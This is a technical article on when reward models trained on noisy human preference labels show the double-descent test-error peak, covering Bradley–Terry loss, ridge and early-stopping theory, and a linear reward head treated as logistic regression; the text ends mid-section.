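# Double Descent under Label Noise and Reward Models Trained on Noisy Human Preferences

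## Background: reward models, noisy labels and the test-error peak

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which should be higher for responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a language model, called the policy, to generate responses that score well. They train the reward model on comparisons, in which an annotator records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Annotators disagree about many of these choices, so a good share of the labels are doubtful.

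In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. Wrong labels in the training data usually make the peak higher.

Reward models may show this peak, because they learn from noisy labels and have far more parameters than comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, puts their size between 350 million and 70 billion parameters. Even the small reward model in *OR Else* (2026), which trains a small network on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter language model, adjusts about a million parameters on 8,000 comparisons, or about 130 per comparison. Such a model should be well past the peak if only parameter count matters, but its position depends at least as much on how it is trained. A huge model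 that stops training early may never fit its wrong labels, and then it never comes near the peak.

### How a reward model learns from one comparison

Engineers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer. This layer turns the model's internal state at the response's last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard design, with labels from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

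In a training step, the model scores the prompt with response A and then with response B. The difference between the scores is the reward gap. A formula converts this gap into the probability that an annotator would pick A, and training then adjusts the parameters to make the annotator's actual choice more probable.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than language models. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

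$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it,

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap, chosen minus rejected, is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the gap would be −1 and the loss would be 1.31.

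| Gap, chosen minus rejected | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 |

A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

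The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement between annotators. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, about 27 annotators in 100 will pick the worse one. Their labels count as noise because they differ from the label the true reward would give. A reward model that has learned the true gap has an average loss of 0.58 on such pairs, and no model can do better on new data. A model that memorises individual labels can push its training loss far lower, but its loss on new comparisons will be higher.

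Experimenters also add noise on purpose, in two ways that are easy to confuse. If all the preference labels are correct to begin with, flipping 20% of them makes 20% wrong, while replacing 20% with coin tosses makes only about 10% wrong, because about half the tosses match the original label.

### Interpolation and the second descent

Training error is the share of training comparisons that the reward model ranks against the label. Test error is the same share for comparisons not used in training. A model interpolates when its training error is zero or nearly zero, which requires fitting the wrong labels too. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a training procedure can only just produce such a model.

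Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size. Very small models miss real structure in the data and have high error on both the training and test sets. Adding parameters lowers both errors at first. Beyond a certain size, the model starts fitting random quirks of the training sample, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. The textbooks therefore recommend choosing the model size with the lowest test error.

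In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to larger models. They trained classifiers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with increasing numbers of random features, which are fixed random functions of the image that the classifier weights and adds up. Test error followed the U and then peaked at 10,000 features, one per image, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell steeply and ended below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues had added no label noise, so a peak can occur without adding any.

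Test error falls again past the threshold, even though every model there fits the training data perfectly. At the threshold, in effect only one setting of the weights fits all the data, and those weights may be very large. With more features, many settings fit, and the procedure in these experiments picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. In a toy example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues report that a scaled measure of the weights' size fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. They only conjecture that the same mechanism applies to neural networks, where training adjusts every layer, though their results are consistent with it.

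Test error can also end higher after the second descent than after the first. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports double descent at both low and high label noise, but with high noise, smaller networks had lower test error than larger ones after long training. A reward model trained on many wrong labels could therefore be past the peak and still have higher test error than a smaller model.

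In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error can peak along training time and sample size as well as model size. Over many epochs (passes through the training data), a large network can improve, get worse around the time it begins to fit the last, hardest labels, and then improve again. Sample size acts in the opposite direction from model size, because more examples are harder to fit. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) isolates this effect by holding the number of parameters fixed while the number of samples grows. A team that trains to interpolation and then collects more comparisons for the same reward model therefore moves back towards the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues describe all three axes with one measure, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit with nearly zero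 training error.

### Early history

The name "double descent" comes from Belkin and colleagues, but the curve is about thirty years older. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data and saw the peak as they varied the number of samples. A year later, Opper and colleagues used statistical mechanics to give the first theoretical result. They proved that, in particular settings and in the limit of very large systems, the error falls as soon as the ratio of samples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000, Duin showed similar curves on real data, plotting error against the number of features.

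Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers overlooked double descent because regularisation and early stopping usually hide it. Loog and colleagues replied in a letter that it "has not been overlooked historically", though they granted that the results for neural networks and random forests went significantly further. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that double descent is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon.

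In the older work, the test-error peak appeared in classifiers that minimise squared error. Linear support vector machines, which look for the widest margin between two classes, improved steadily on the same kind of problem, and so did a closely related perceptron. Reward models do not minimise squared error either, so the regression result does not automatically apply to them.

### Accuracy, log loss and the reward of the policy

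A claim that a reward model "gets worse" near the threshold can refer to any of three measurements. Most benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. In practice, researchers can check the rankings only against labels, and noise in those labels limits measured accuracy. On pairs with a true reward gap of 1, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 73% of the labels. Held-out log loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons that the model has not seen. The true reward of the policy is the quality of a language model's responses after it has trained on the reward model's scores, judged by the standard that the labels were supposed to capture.

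Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, but log loss increases sharply when a model is confidently wrong. If a reward model ranks seven of ten held-out comparisons correctly, with a gap of 1 on every pair, its average log loss is 0.61. Multiplying all its scores by five leaves its accuracy unchanged but raises its loss to 1.51, more than twice the 0.69 of a model that scores all responses equally.

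Classification error and log loss can diverge widely in image classifiers. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks on ten-class images after replacing every label with a random one. With nothing to learn, a network that hedges and one that is confidently wrong have the same expected classification error, but the confident one has a higher log loss. Near the threshold, log loss reached 8.66, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess over the ten classes.

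A reward model's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well the policy trained on it will perform. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that is almost completely inaccurate. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, which makes the training gradient very small. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, found that its accuracy scores predict results well when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For RLHF, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage.

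A peak in log loss might therefore never affect the policy. Developers commonly normalise reward scores before training on them, which would undo the inflation if every score were simply multiplied by five. Conversely, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, a few badly overrated responses can do damage that hardly shows in the average error over ordinary pairs. Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard towards a learned reward that the true reward stalls or falls, and it can happen with reward models that are nowhere near an interpolation threshold.

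### When to expect a peak

Four conditions normally have to hold together before a pronounced peak appears.

1. The labels contain noise, or the model cannot express the rule behind them (misspecification). Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest peaks with label noise but regard noise as a stand-in for misspecification. Preferences can supply both. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices, and Fang and colleagues count such cycles as a basic limitation of the Bradley–Terry model.

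2. Training runs until the model fits nearly every training label. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect double descent where early stopping prevents this, although they did find one image task on which a peak survived the best possible stopping time. The usual practice for reward models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a single pass through the comparisons, precisely to avoid overfitting.

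3. The model is close to the threshold. Belkin and colleagues observed the peak only within a narrow range of sizes. An experiment with three or four reward models of widely spaced sizes could step right over it, so a smooth curve from such an experiment is weak evidence that no peak exists.

4. Regularisation, meaning any device that holds a model back from an exact fit, is weak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that appropriate regularisation removes the effect, and that this may be why studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show it. The amount matters, though: Nakkiran and colleagues list a network with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, that still peaked when 20% of its labels were wrong.

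## Theory of linear regression: why the peak appears and what removes it

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of features, and mathematicians can calculate its whole double-descent curve exactly. A reward model comes close to this setting if its developer freezes the language model and trains only a final linear layer. The reward gap between two responses is then a weighted sum of the differences between their features, which are the numbers in the language model's internal state. Reward models minimise the preference loss instead of squared error, which moves the interpolation threshold, but squared error makes it easier to see how wrong labels lead to wrong weights.

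### The set-up

Take $n$ training examples, each with a vector $x$ of $p$ features and a label

$$y = x^\top \beta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta$ is the vector of true weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. This noise is added to every label; it does not flip labels or replace them at random. The squared length of the true weights, $r^2 = \lVert\beta\rVert^2$, measures the strength of the signal, and $\gamma = p/n$ is the ratio of features to examples.

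When $\gamma$ is below 1, least squares has a single solution, which generally does not fit the noisy labels exactly. When $\gamma$ is above 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label, and ridgeless regression takes the shortest one. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero weights and runs to convergence (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

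The excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value $x^\top\beta$ on new examples. It excludes the noise in the new labels, which no model could predict. In the simplest case, the features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A predictor that always outputs zero then has an excess risk of $r^2$.

### How small singular values magnify label noise

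Suppose a linear model has one feature and is trained on one example, where the feature's value is 0.1 and the label is too high by 1. To fit this label exactly, the weight has to be too high by 10, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. On a new example where the feature's value is 1, the prediction is then too high by 10.

The same thing happens with many features. Stack the training examples into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, splits the feature space into perpendicular directions $v_i$. Each has a singular value $d_i$, which measures how much the training examples vary along that direction, and a matching unit vector $u_i$ with one entry per example. Along any direction with $d_i > 0$, least squares estimates the weight as

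$$v_i^\top\hat\beta = v_i^\top\beta + \frac{u_i^\top\varepsilon}{d_i}.$$

The noise term $u_i^\top\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and dividing it by $d_i$ changes its variance to $\sigma^2/d_i^2$. For isotropic features, the variance part of the excess risk is the sum of these terms:

$$V = \sigma^2\sum_{d_i>0}\frac{1}{d_i^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{s_i>0}\frac{1}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{d_i^2}{n}.$$

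A single direction in which the training data hardly vary can therefore dominate the error. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero $s_i$ spread over the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$ when $n$ and $p$ are large and the features are independent. The lower end of this interval is 0.086 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.0026 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and zero at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst direction has about 380 times the noise variance of a direction with $s_i = 1$.

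Past the threshold, the lower end rises again, to 0.17 at $\gamma = 2$ and 4.7 at $\gamma = 10$. With many more features than examples, the rows of $X$ are nearly perpendicular to one another, so $X$ has no tiny nonzero singular values. In the one-example case, if the example gains a second feature with value 1, the shortest vector of weight errors that fits the label error is about (0.10, 0.99). Its length is just under 1, compared with 10 for the single feature. With 100 features that all equal 1, each weight is off by only 0.01, and the vector's length is 0.1.

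This spreading also introduces bias. The shortest solution always lies in the space that the $n$ training examples span, so it has no component perpendicular to that space. On average, the space contains only a fraction $n/p = 1/\gamma$ of the squared length of $\beta$. The model misses the rest, which gives a bias term of $r^2(1-1/\gamma)$.

### The risk formula and a worked example

Putting bias and variance together, Hastie and colleagues give the excess risk of ridgeless regression with isotropic features, in the limit where $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion:

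$$R(\gamma) = \begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

They derive a similar formula for the squared length of the estimated weights. The table gives the values of both formulas for $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Features per example, γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of the weights |
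|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 0.61 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess risk of 5 here, and close to the threshold the trained model has about twice that risk. Ridgeless regression beats the zero predictor only below $\gamma = 0.83$ or above $\gamma = 1.25$. Past the peak, its risk falls to a minimum of about 3.5 near $\gamma = 1.8$ and then climbs slowly towards 5. The best model size in this example is below the threshold, because the risk above it never returns to the low values found below it.

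When label noise is high enough that $\sigma^2 \ge r^2$, the dip disappears. At every size beyond the threshold, ridgeless regression then has higher error than predicting zero, and its second descent only brings the error closer to that of predicting zero.

The table also shows that adding data can increase the excess risk. With the number of features fixed, going from one example for every 2 features to one for every 1.1 triples the excess risk, from 3.5 to 10.5.

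The weight vector is longest near the threshold, as Belkin and colleagues found in their experiments. But a shorter weight vector does not always mean a better model. At $\gamma = 10$ its squared length is 0.61, far below the true value of 5, and the model has lost most of the signal along with the noise.

### When bigger models are better

The formula assumes that the model is well specified, meaning its features capture the whole signal at every size. In practice, a larger model usually has relevant features that a smaller one lacks. Hastie and colleagues represent this by letting the $p$ visible features capture only a fraction $\kappa$ of the signal. If the hidden features are independent of the visible ones, their contribution acts exactly like label noise. The noise variance in the formula grows from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + r^2(1-\kappa)$, and the missing signal adds another $r^2(1-\kappa)$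 to the risk.

The best model size depends on how fast the missing fraction shrinks. One of their examples sets this fraction to $(1+\gamma)^{-1.5}$. With $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before, the excess risk at $\gamma = 1.1$ is then about 28 instead of 10.5. The lowest risk below the threshold is 4.93, barely better than predicting zero, and the lowest overall is 4.33, at about $\gamma = 3.5$. The best model is now past the peak, but its advantage is modest and the risk rises again at larger sizes.

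A different structure, the latent-space model, removes that final rise. In this model, the label depends on a small number of hidden quantities, and each visible feature is a noisy measurement of them. For a reward model, the hidden quantities might be the correctness and clarity of a response, each of which affects thousands of numbers inside the network. Extra features help average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues find that, for natural choices of the parameters, the risk falls steadily beyond the threshold and approaches its lowest value as the number of features per example goes to infinity.

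Interpolation can be the best choice even when labels are noisy. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco, 2021) analyses data whose features vary a lot along some directions, called strong, and little along others, called weak. If the true weights are larger along the strong directions and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, any positive penalty increases the risk. The weak directions already act as a penalty because they absorb label noise without affecting predictions much.

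This structure also makes the peak harder to locate. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) reports one simulation with 30 features, 15 with a variance of 10 and 15 with a variance of 1. Without a penalty, test error peaked twice as the sample grew, at about 15 examples and again at 30. Richards and colleagues find an additional peak beyond the interpolation threshold. According to *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), the familiar single peak depends on a homogeneous data matrix, and data augmentation that leaves patterned zeros in the matrix produces several peaks. The ratio of a reward model's parameters to its comparisons therefore does not reliably indicate the model's position on the curve.

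### What a penalty does

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert b\rVert^2$ to the average squared error, where $b$ is the vector of weights to be fitted. Along each direction, the penalty multiplies the least-squares estimate by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. This keeps most of the estimate in directions with a large $s_i$ and shrinks it almost to zero in directions with a tiny $s_i$, where the noise is worst.

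For isotropic features, the penalty with the lowest excess risk is $\lambda^* = \sigma^2\gamma/r^2$, so noisier labels call for a stronger penalty. Substituting it into the ridge formula of Hastie and colleagues gives

$$R^*(\gamma) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda^*)^2+4\gamma\lambda^*}-(1-\gamma+\lambda^*)}{2\lambda^*}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$, with the same signal and noise as before, $\lambda^*$ is 0.2 and the risk is $(\sqrt{0.84}-0.2)/0.4 = 1.79$, whereas the risk without a penalty is infinite.

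| γ | Best penalty, λ* | Excess risk with the best penalty | Excess risk without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.59 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.79 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.98 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.11 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.59 | 4.61 |

The penalty removes the peak. Its effect is largest near the threshold and small at ten features per example, so a developer who trains a very large model without a penalty and sees no harm has learned little about what would happen at $\gamma = 1$.

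In practice, $\sigma^2$ and $r^2$ are unknown, but a developer can choose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on examples held out of training. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features, the penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation performs as well as the ideal one in the large-sample limit.

Even a small penalty can remove the peak. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports a least-squares fit of two-class labels on random features, with 512 training examples and 20% label noise. Excess classification risk was 0.034 with 64 features, rose to 0.33 with 528, and fell to 0.099 with 4,096. A penalty of 0.01 removed the peak.

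### Proofs that tuning makes the risk monotone

Even after one peak is smoothed out, more data or more features may still increase the risk. But for isotropic Gaussian features, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that with the best penalty, an extra training example never increases the expected risk. Unlike the formulas above, their theorem holds for every finite $n$ and $p$, every noise level and every true $\beta$.

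The proof is short. With the best penalty, the expected excess risk is the average, over random training sets, of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{d_i^2+p\sigma^2/r^2}.$$

Adding a row to $X$ never makes any of its singular values smaller, and every term in the sum falls as its $d_i$ grows, so the risk cannot rise. The penalty also removes the peak, because a direction with $d_i$ near zero then contributes at most $r^2/p$ to the sum, whereas without the penalty its contribution has no limit.

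The result also holds for any penalty stronger than the best one, so a penalty that is too strong reduces accuracy somewhat but does not bring the peak back. A second theorem shows that when a model is trained on a random projection of the features onto fewer dimensions, adding dimensions never increases test error, again with the best penalty at each size. In experiments with convolutional networks on a 100-class image task, Nakkiran and colleagues found that with tuned weight decay, test error mostly fell as the networks grew, although no single value was best for every network size.

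They left the case of correlated Gaussian features as a conjecture. Patil and Du (2023) proved this conjecture in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, in the limit where $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. Their proof covers quite general data and doesn't require a linear relationship between features and labels, but it does require the signal-to-noise ratio to stay fixed across the problems being compared.

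Even when risk is monotone, it can still change abruptly at the threshold. For very strong signals, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) shows that the risk of tuned ridge stays bounded for $\gamma < 1$, grows like $r$ at $\gamma = 1$, and grows like $r^2$ for $\gamma > 1$. With $r^2 = 500$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formula above gives a risk of about 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 22 at $\gamma = 1$ and 251 at $\gamma = 2$. The risk climbs because there are too few examples to estimate all the weights, and no penalty can supply the missing information.

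The first of two complications for reward models is uneven noise. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two features, in which 98% of examples involve a feature with perfectly reliable labels and 2% involve one whose labels are pure noise of size 20. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected risk rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. The same penalty applies to both features, although the clean one needs little shrinkage and the noisy one needs a lot. Preference labels probably have uneven noise too, since some pairs are much harder to judge than others, but the increase in this example is tiny.

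A reward model also faces distribution shift, because the policy whose responses it scores keeps changing. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that the monotone result still holds under such a shift if the penalty is optimal for the new distribution. That penalty may differ from the best one for the training distribution, and it can even be negative. They also prove a partial converse, in which badly chosen penalties leave the risk non-monotone. The full guarantee therefore does not extend to the policy's later responses if the penalty is tuned on held-out comparisons from the original dataset.

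### Early stopping as a penalty

Developers of reward models often rely on short training rather than an explicit penalty. In linear regression, the two are nearly interchangeable. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow that starts from zero weights covers a fraction $1-e^{-ts_i}$ of the distance to the least-squares estimate along direction $i$ by time $t$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ covers a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. The two fractions are similar when $t = 1/\lambda$.

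At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best penalty is 0.18 and the matching time is about 5.6. Along a direction with $s_i = 1$, ridge covers 85% of the distance and gradient flow more than 99%. Along the worst direction, with $s_i = 0.0026$, both cover about 1.4%. Without a penalty or early stopping, the worst direction has about 380 times the noise variance of a direction with $s_i = 1$. With either one, it has 0.08 times as much. To cover 95% of the distance, gradient flow needs a time of about 3 along a direction with $s_i = 1$ and about 1,100 along the worst one. Training fits well-supported patterns early and the most noise-sensitive directions very late, which leaves a wide window for stopping.

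Ali and colleagues turn this similarity into a bound. For any feature matrix, true weights $\beta$ and stopping time $t$, the expected squared error of the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ (their abstract rounds this to 1.69). For predictions on new examples, they prove the same bound only on average over possible values of $\beta$. With isotropic features, however, the prediction error equals the error of the weights, so the bound holds for every $\beta$.

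When each method uses its best setting, the average risk of early stopping is at most 1.2147 times that of ridge. In the running example at $\gamma = 1$, the best stopping time therefore keeps the risk below about 2.2, whereas the risk at convergence is infinite. The two methods were even closer in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, where the ratio of their lowest risks was 1.0036.

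Ridge does not always beat gradient flow. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which ridge is the best continuous spectral filter. These filters, which include gradient flow, shrink each direction by an amount that depends continuously on its $s_i$. Roughly, ridge is optimal when the squared true weights are spread evenly over the directions in which the features vary. If they are concentrated in some of those directions, another filter can do better.

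These results support early stopping as a remedy for the peak, but they give no protection when training stops far too late, because a very long training time corresponds to a very small ridge penalty. Training time in this theory is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so the amount of regularisation from a single pass over the preference comparisons also depends on the learning rate. The proofs assume squared error, steps computed on the full dataset and a start from zero weights, whereas reward models use a different loss, train on small batches and start from a pretrained network. Hastie and colleagues expect that choosing the stopping time by cross-validation would work as well as choosing a ridge penalty that way, but they did not prove it.

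### Gross errors in the labels

So far, the noise has had the same modest variance for every label, but a careless annotator or a software fault can produce much larger errors in a minority of labels. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated such errors with 50 training examples and a true signal that used 20 features. The simulation added 100 to the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples, or corrupted some of their features instead, and tested on clean data. With very many features, the least-squares interpolator showed a second descent and ended with lower test error than several methods designed to resist outliers.

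This is surprising, since a single bad label can change an ordinary least squares fit by any amount. For the scenarios with independent features, the risk formula suggests that the interpolator spreads the label errors across so many features that they do little harm, but that it also learns very little. Adding 100 to a tenth of the labels gives an average squared error of 1,000 per label, while the signal $r^2$ is about 20 when the true coefficients are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Noise is then far stronger than signal, and the formula gives the interpolator a higher risk than predicting zero at every model size, with the gap shrinking as features are added. Werner's other scenarios, with correlated features, leave more room for learning.

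Wrong preference labels are milder in that a flipped choice changes the label by only a limited amount, but they are harder to spot because no single label looks like an outlier.

### Rare but severe failures

The risk formula describes a typical large dataset. A team trains on one particular dataset, however, and may be unlucky. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study how often the excess risk of ridgeless regression lands far above its typical value. For fixed $n$ and $p$, the probability that the variance part exceeds a large value $x$ falls roughly like

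$$x^{-(|p-n|+1)/2}.$$

When $p = n$, the probability that the risk exceeds a large value $x$ falls as $x^{-1/2}$, which is so slow that the average risk is infinite. When $p$ and $n$ differ by 9, the exponent is −5, so doubling $x$ makes exceeding it about 32 times less likely. The cause is again a small singular value, since one direction with almost no variation in the training data is enough to produce a severe failure.

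Away from the threshold, the probability that the risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount shrinks on the scale of $e^{-c\,n\log n}$ without a penalty, where $c = |1-\gamma|/2$. With a fixed ridge penalty, it shrinks at least as fast as an exponential in $-n^2$. Zhu and Lu also show that a different interpolator would not help, because this probability has a lower bound on the same $n\log n$ scale for any linear method that fits every noisy label exactly.

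How much this gap matters in practice depends on the size of the dataset. With 100 examples and $\gamma = 2$, the leading term gives a probability near $10^{-100}$. Reward models usually train on thousands of comparisons or more, so this kind of bad luck should matter only for very small datasets or models very close to the threshold.

### When one annotator labels many pairs

Most of the theory treats label errors as independent. Preference datasets break this assumption, because each annotator labels many comparisons and may repeat the same mistakes. Lee and Lee (2024), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, extend the analysis to correlated errors in models with more features than examples. Let $\Omega$ be the matrix of error variances and covariances. They prove that the expected variance part of the risk is

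$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Omega)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}\left((X^\top X)^{+}\Sigma\right)\right],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features and the superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists even when $X^\top X$ has no ordinary one. The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega)$ adds up only the individual error variances. Correlations between errors drop out entirely, so ten related mistakes do the same expected damage as ten unrelated ones of the same size.

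They illustrate this with census data on the wages of 1,415 demographic groups, using between 209 and 2,182 features. When they added noise that was partly shared within clusters and kept its total variance constant, the test-error curves were almost identical for every degree of clustering, especially beyond the threshold.

The theorem assumes that the errors are independent of the features, and many annotator habits violate this. If an annotator favours long responses, the error depends on length, which the features very likely encode, and the regression learns the preference for length as though it were part of the true reward. With more data from the same annotator, the regression only estimates that preference more precisely. This bias is separate from the interpolation peak, and neither a larger model nor a well-tuned penalty would remove it. The theorem also assumes that the training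 examples are statistically interchangeable, which may not hold if annotators receive different kinds of prompts.

### Networks that learn their own features

Neural networks most closely resemble linear regression when training barely changes their weights. The network's output is then approximately linear in the weight changes, and its gradients at the initial weights act as fixed features. Hastie and colleagues call this the lazy training regime and limit their claims about networks to it. They warn that an interpolator could behave significantly differently outside this regime, because the network then learns its features along with its predictions.

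The isotropic formula cannot describe real reward models. At $\gamma = 130$, the ratio for the small reward model in *OR Else*, ridgeless regression with isotropic features would miss more than 99% of the signal, and with billions of parameters it would learn almost nothing. Reward models do learn, so their features must be far from isotropic, or training must improve them, or both. Pretraining probably helps by giving the network strong directions that already track qualities people care about. If so, the latent-space results are the better guide, and they predict much better performance for very large models.

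Theory is less complete for networks that do learn features. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies a nonlinear network whose output depends quadratically on its weights. It finds double descent, with an interpolation peak as the penalty goes to zero. In simulations, training to the end gave a higher error than stopping at the best moment, even with clean labels, and label noise widened the gap. These findings agree with the linear theory, but the analysis does not determine exactly when double descent occurs. The linear model also cannot represent a network that changes its features to memorise particular wrong labels, so only experiments can show how much damage that does.

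## Theory of the preference loss: where the threshold lies for a reward model

The preference loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows in favor of the response the annotator chose, so a reward model has no numerical target to match, as linear regression does. Its interpolation threshold therefore falls at a different model size than in linear regression, its error peak has a different shape, and its scores can grow without limit once it fits every label.

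### A linear reward head as a classifier

Suppose again that a developer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer, called the reward head. A response with feature vector $\phi$ gets the score $w^\top\phi$, where $w$ holds the head's $p$ weights. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The reward gap is then $w^\top z_i$, and the average loss over $n$ comparisons is

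$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-w^\top z_i}\right).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to feature differences. It has no intercept because a constant added to both scores cancels in their difference.

The head agrees with every training label if $w^\top z_i > 0$ for all $i$. If some $w$ satisfies this condition, the data are linearly separable, and separability is the interpolation threshold for this loss. Fitting the labels exactly in regression means solving $n$ equations, which takes about $n$ weights. Here $w$ only has to satisfy $n$ inequalities, each of which restricts it to one side of a plane. These are easier to satisfy, so the threshold comes at fewer features than comparisons.

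### Random labels: Cover's count

In the 1960s, Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear model can fit labels that are pure noise, as if annotators had tossed a fair coin for every pair. With two features and three comparisons, each comparison defines a line of weight vectors that score its two responses equally. The three lines pass through the origin and cut the plane into six sectors, each giving a different ranking of the three pairs. Three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes, and for six of them some weight vector fits all three labels.

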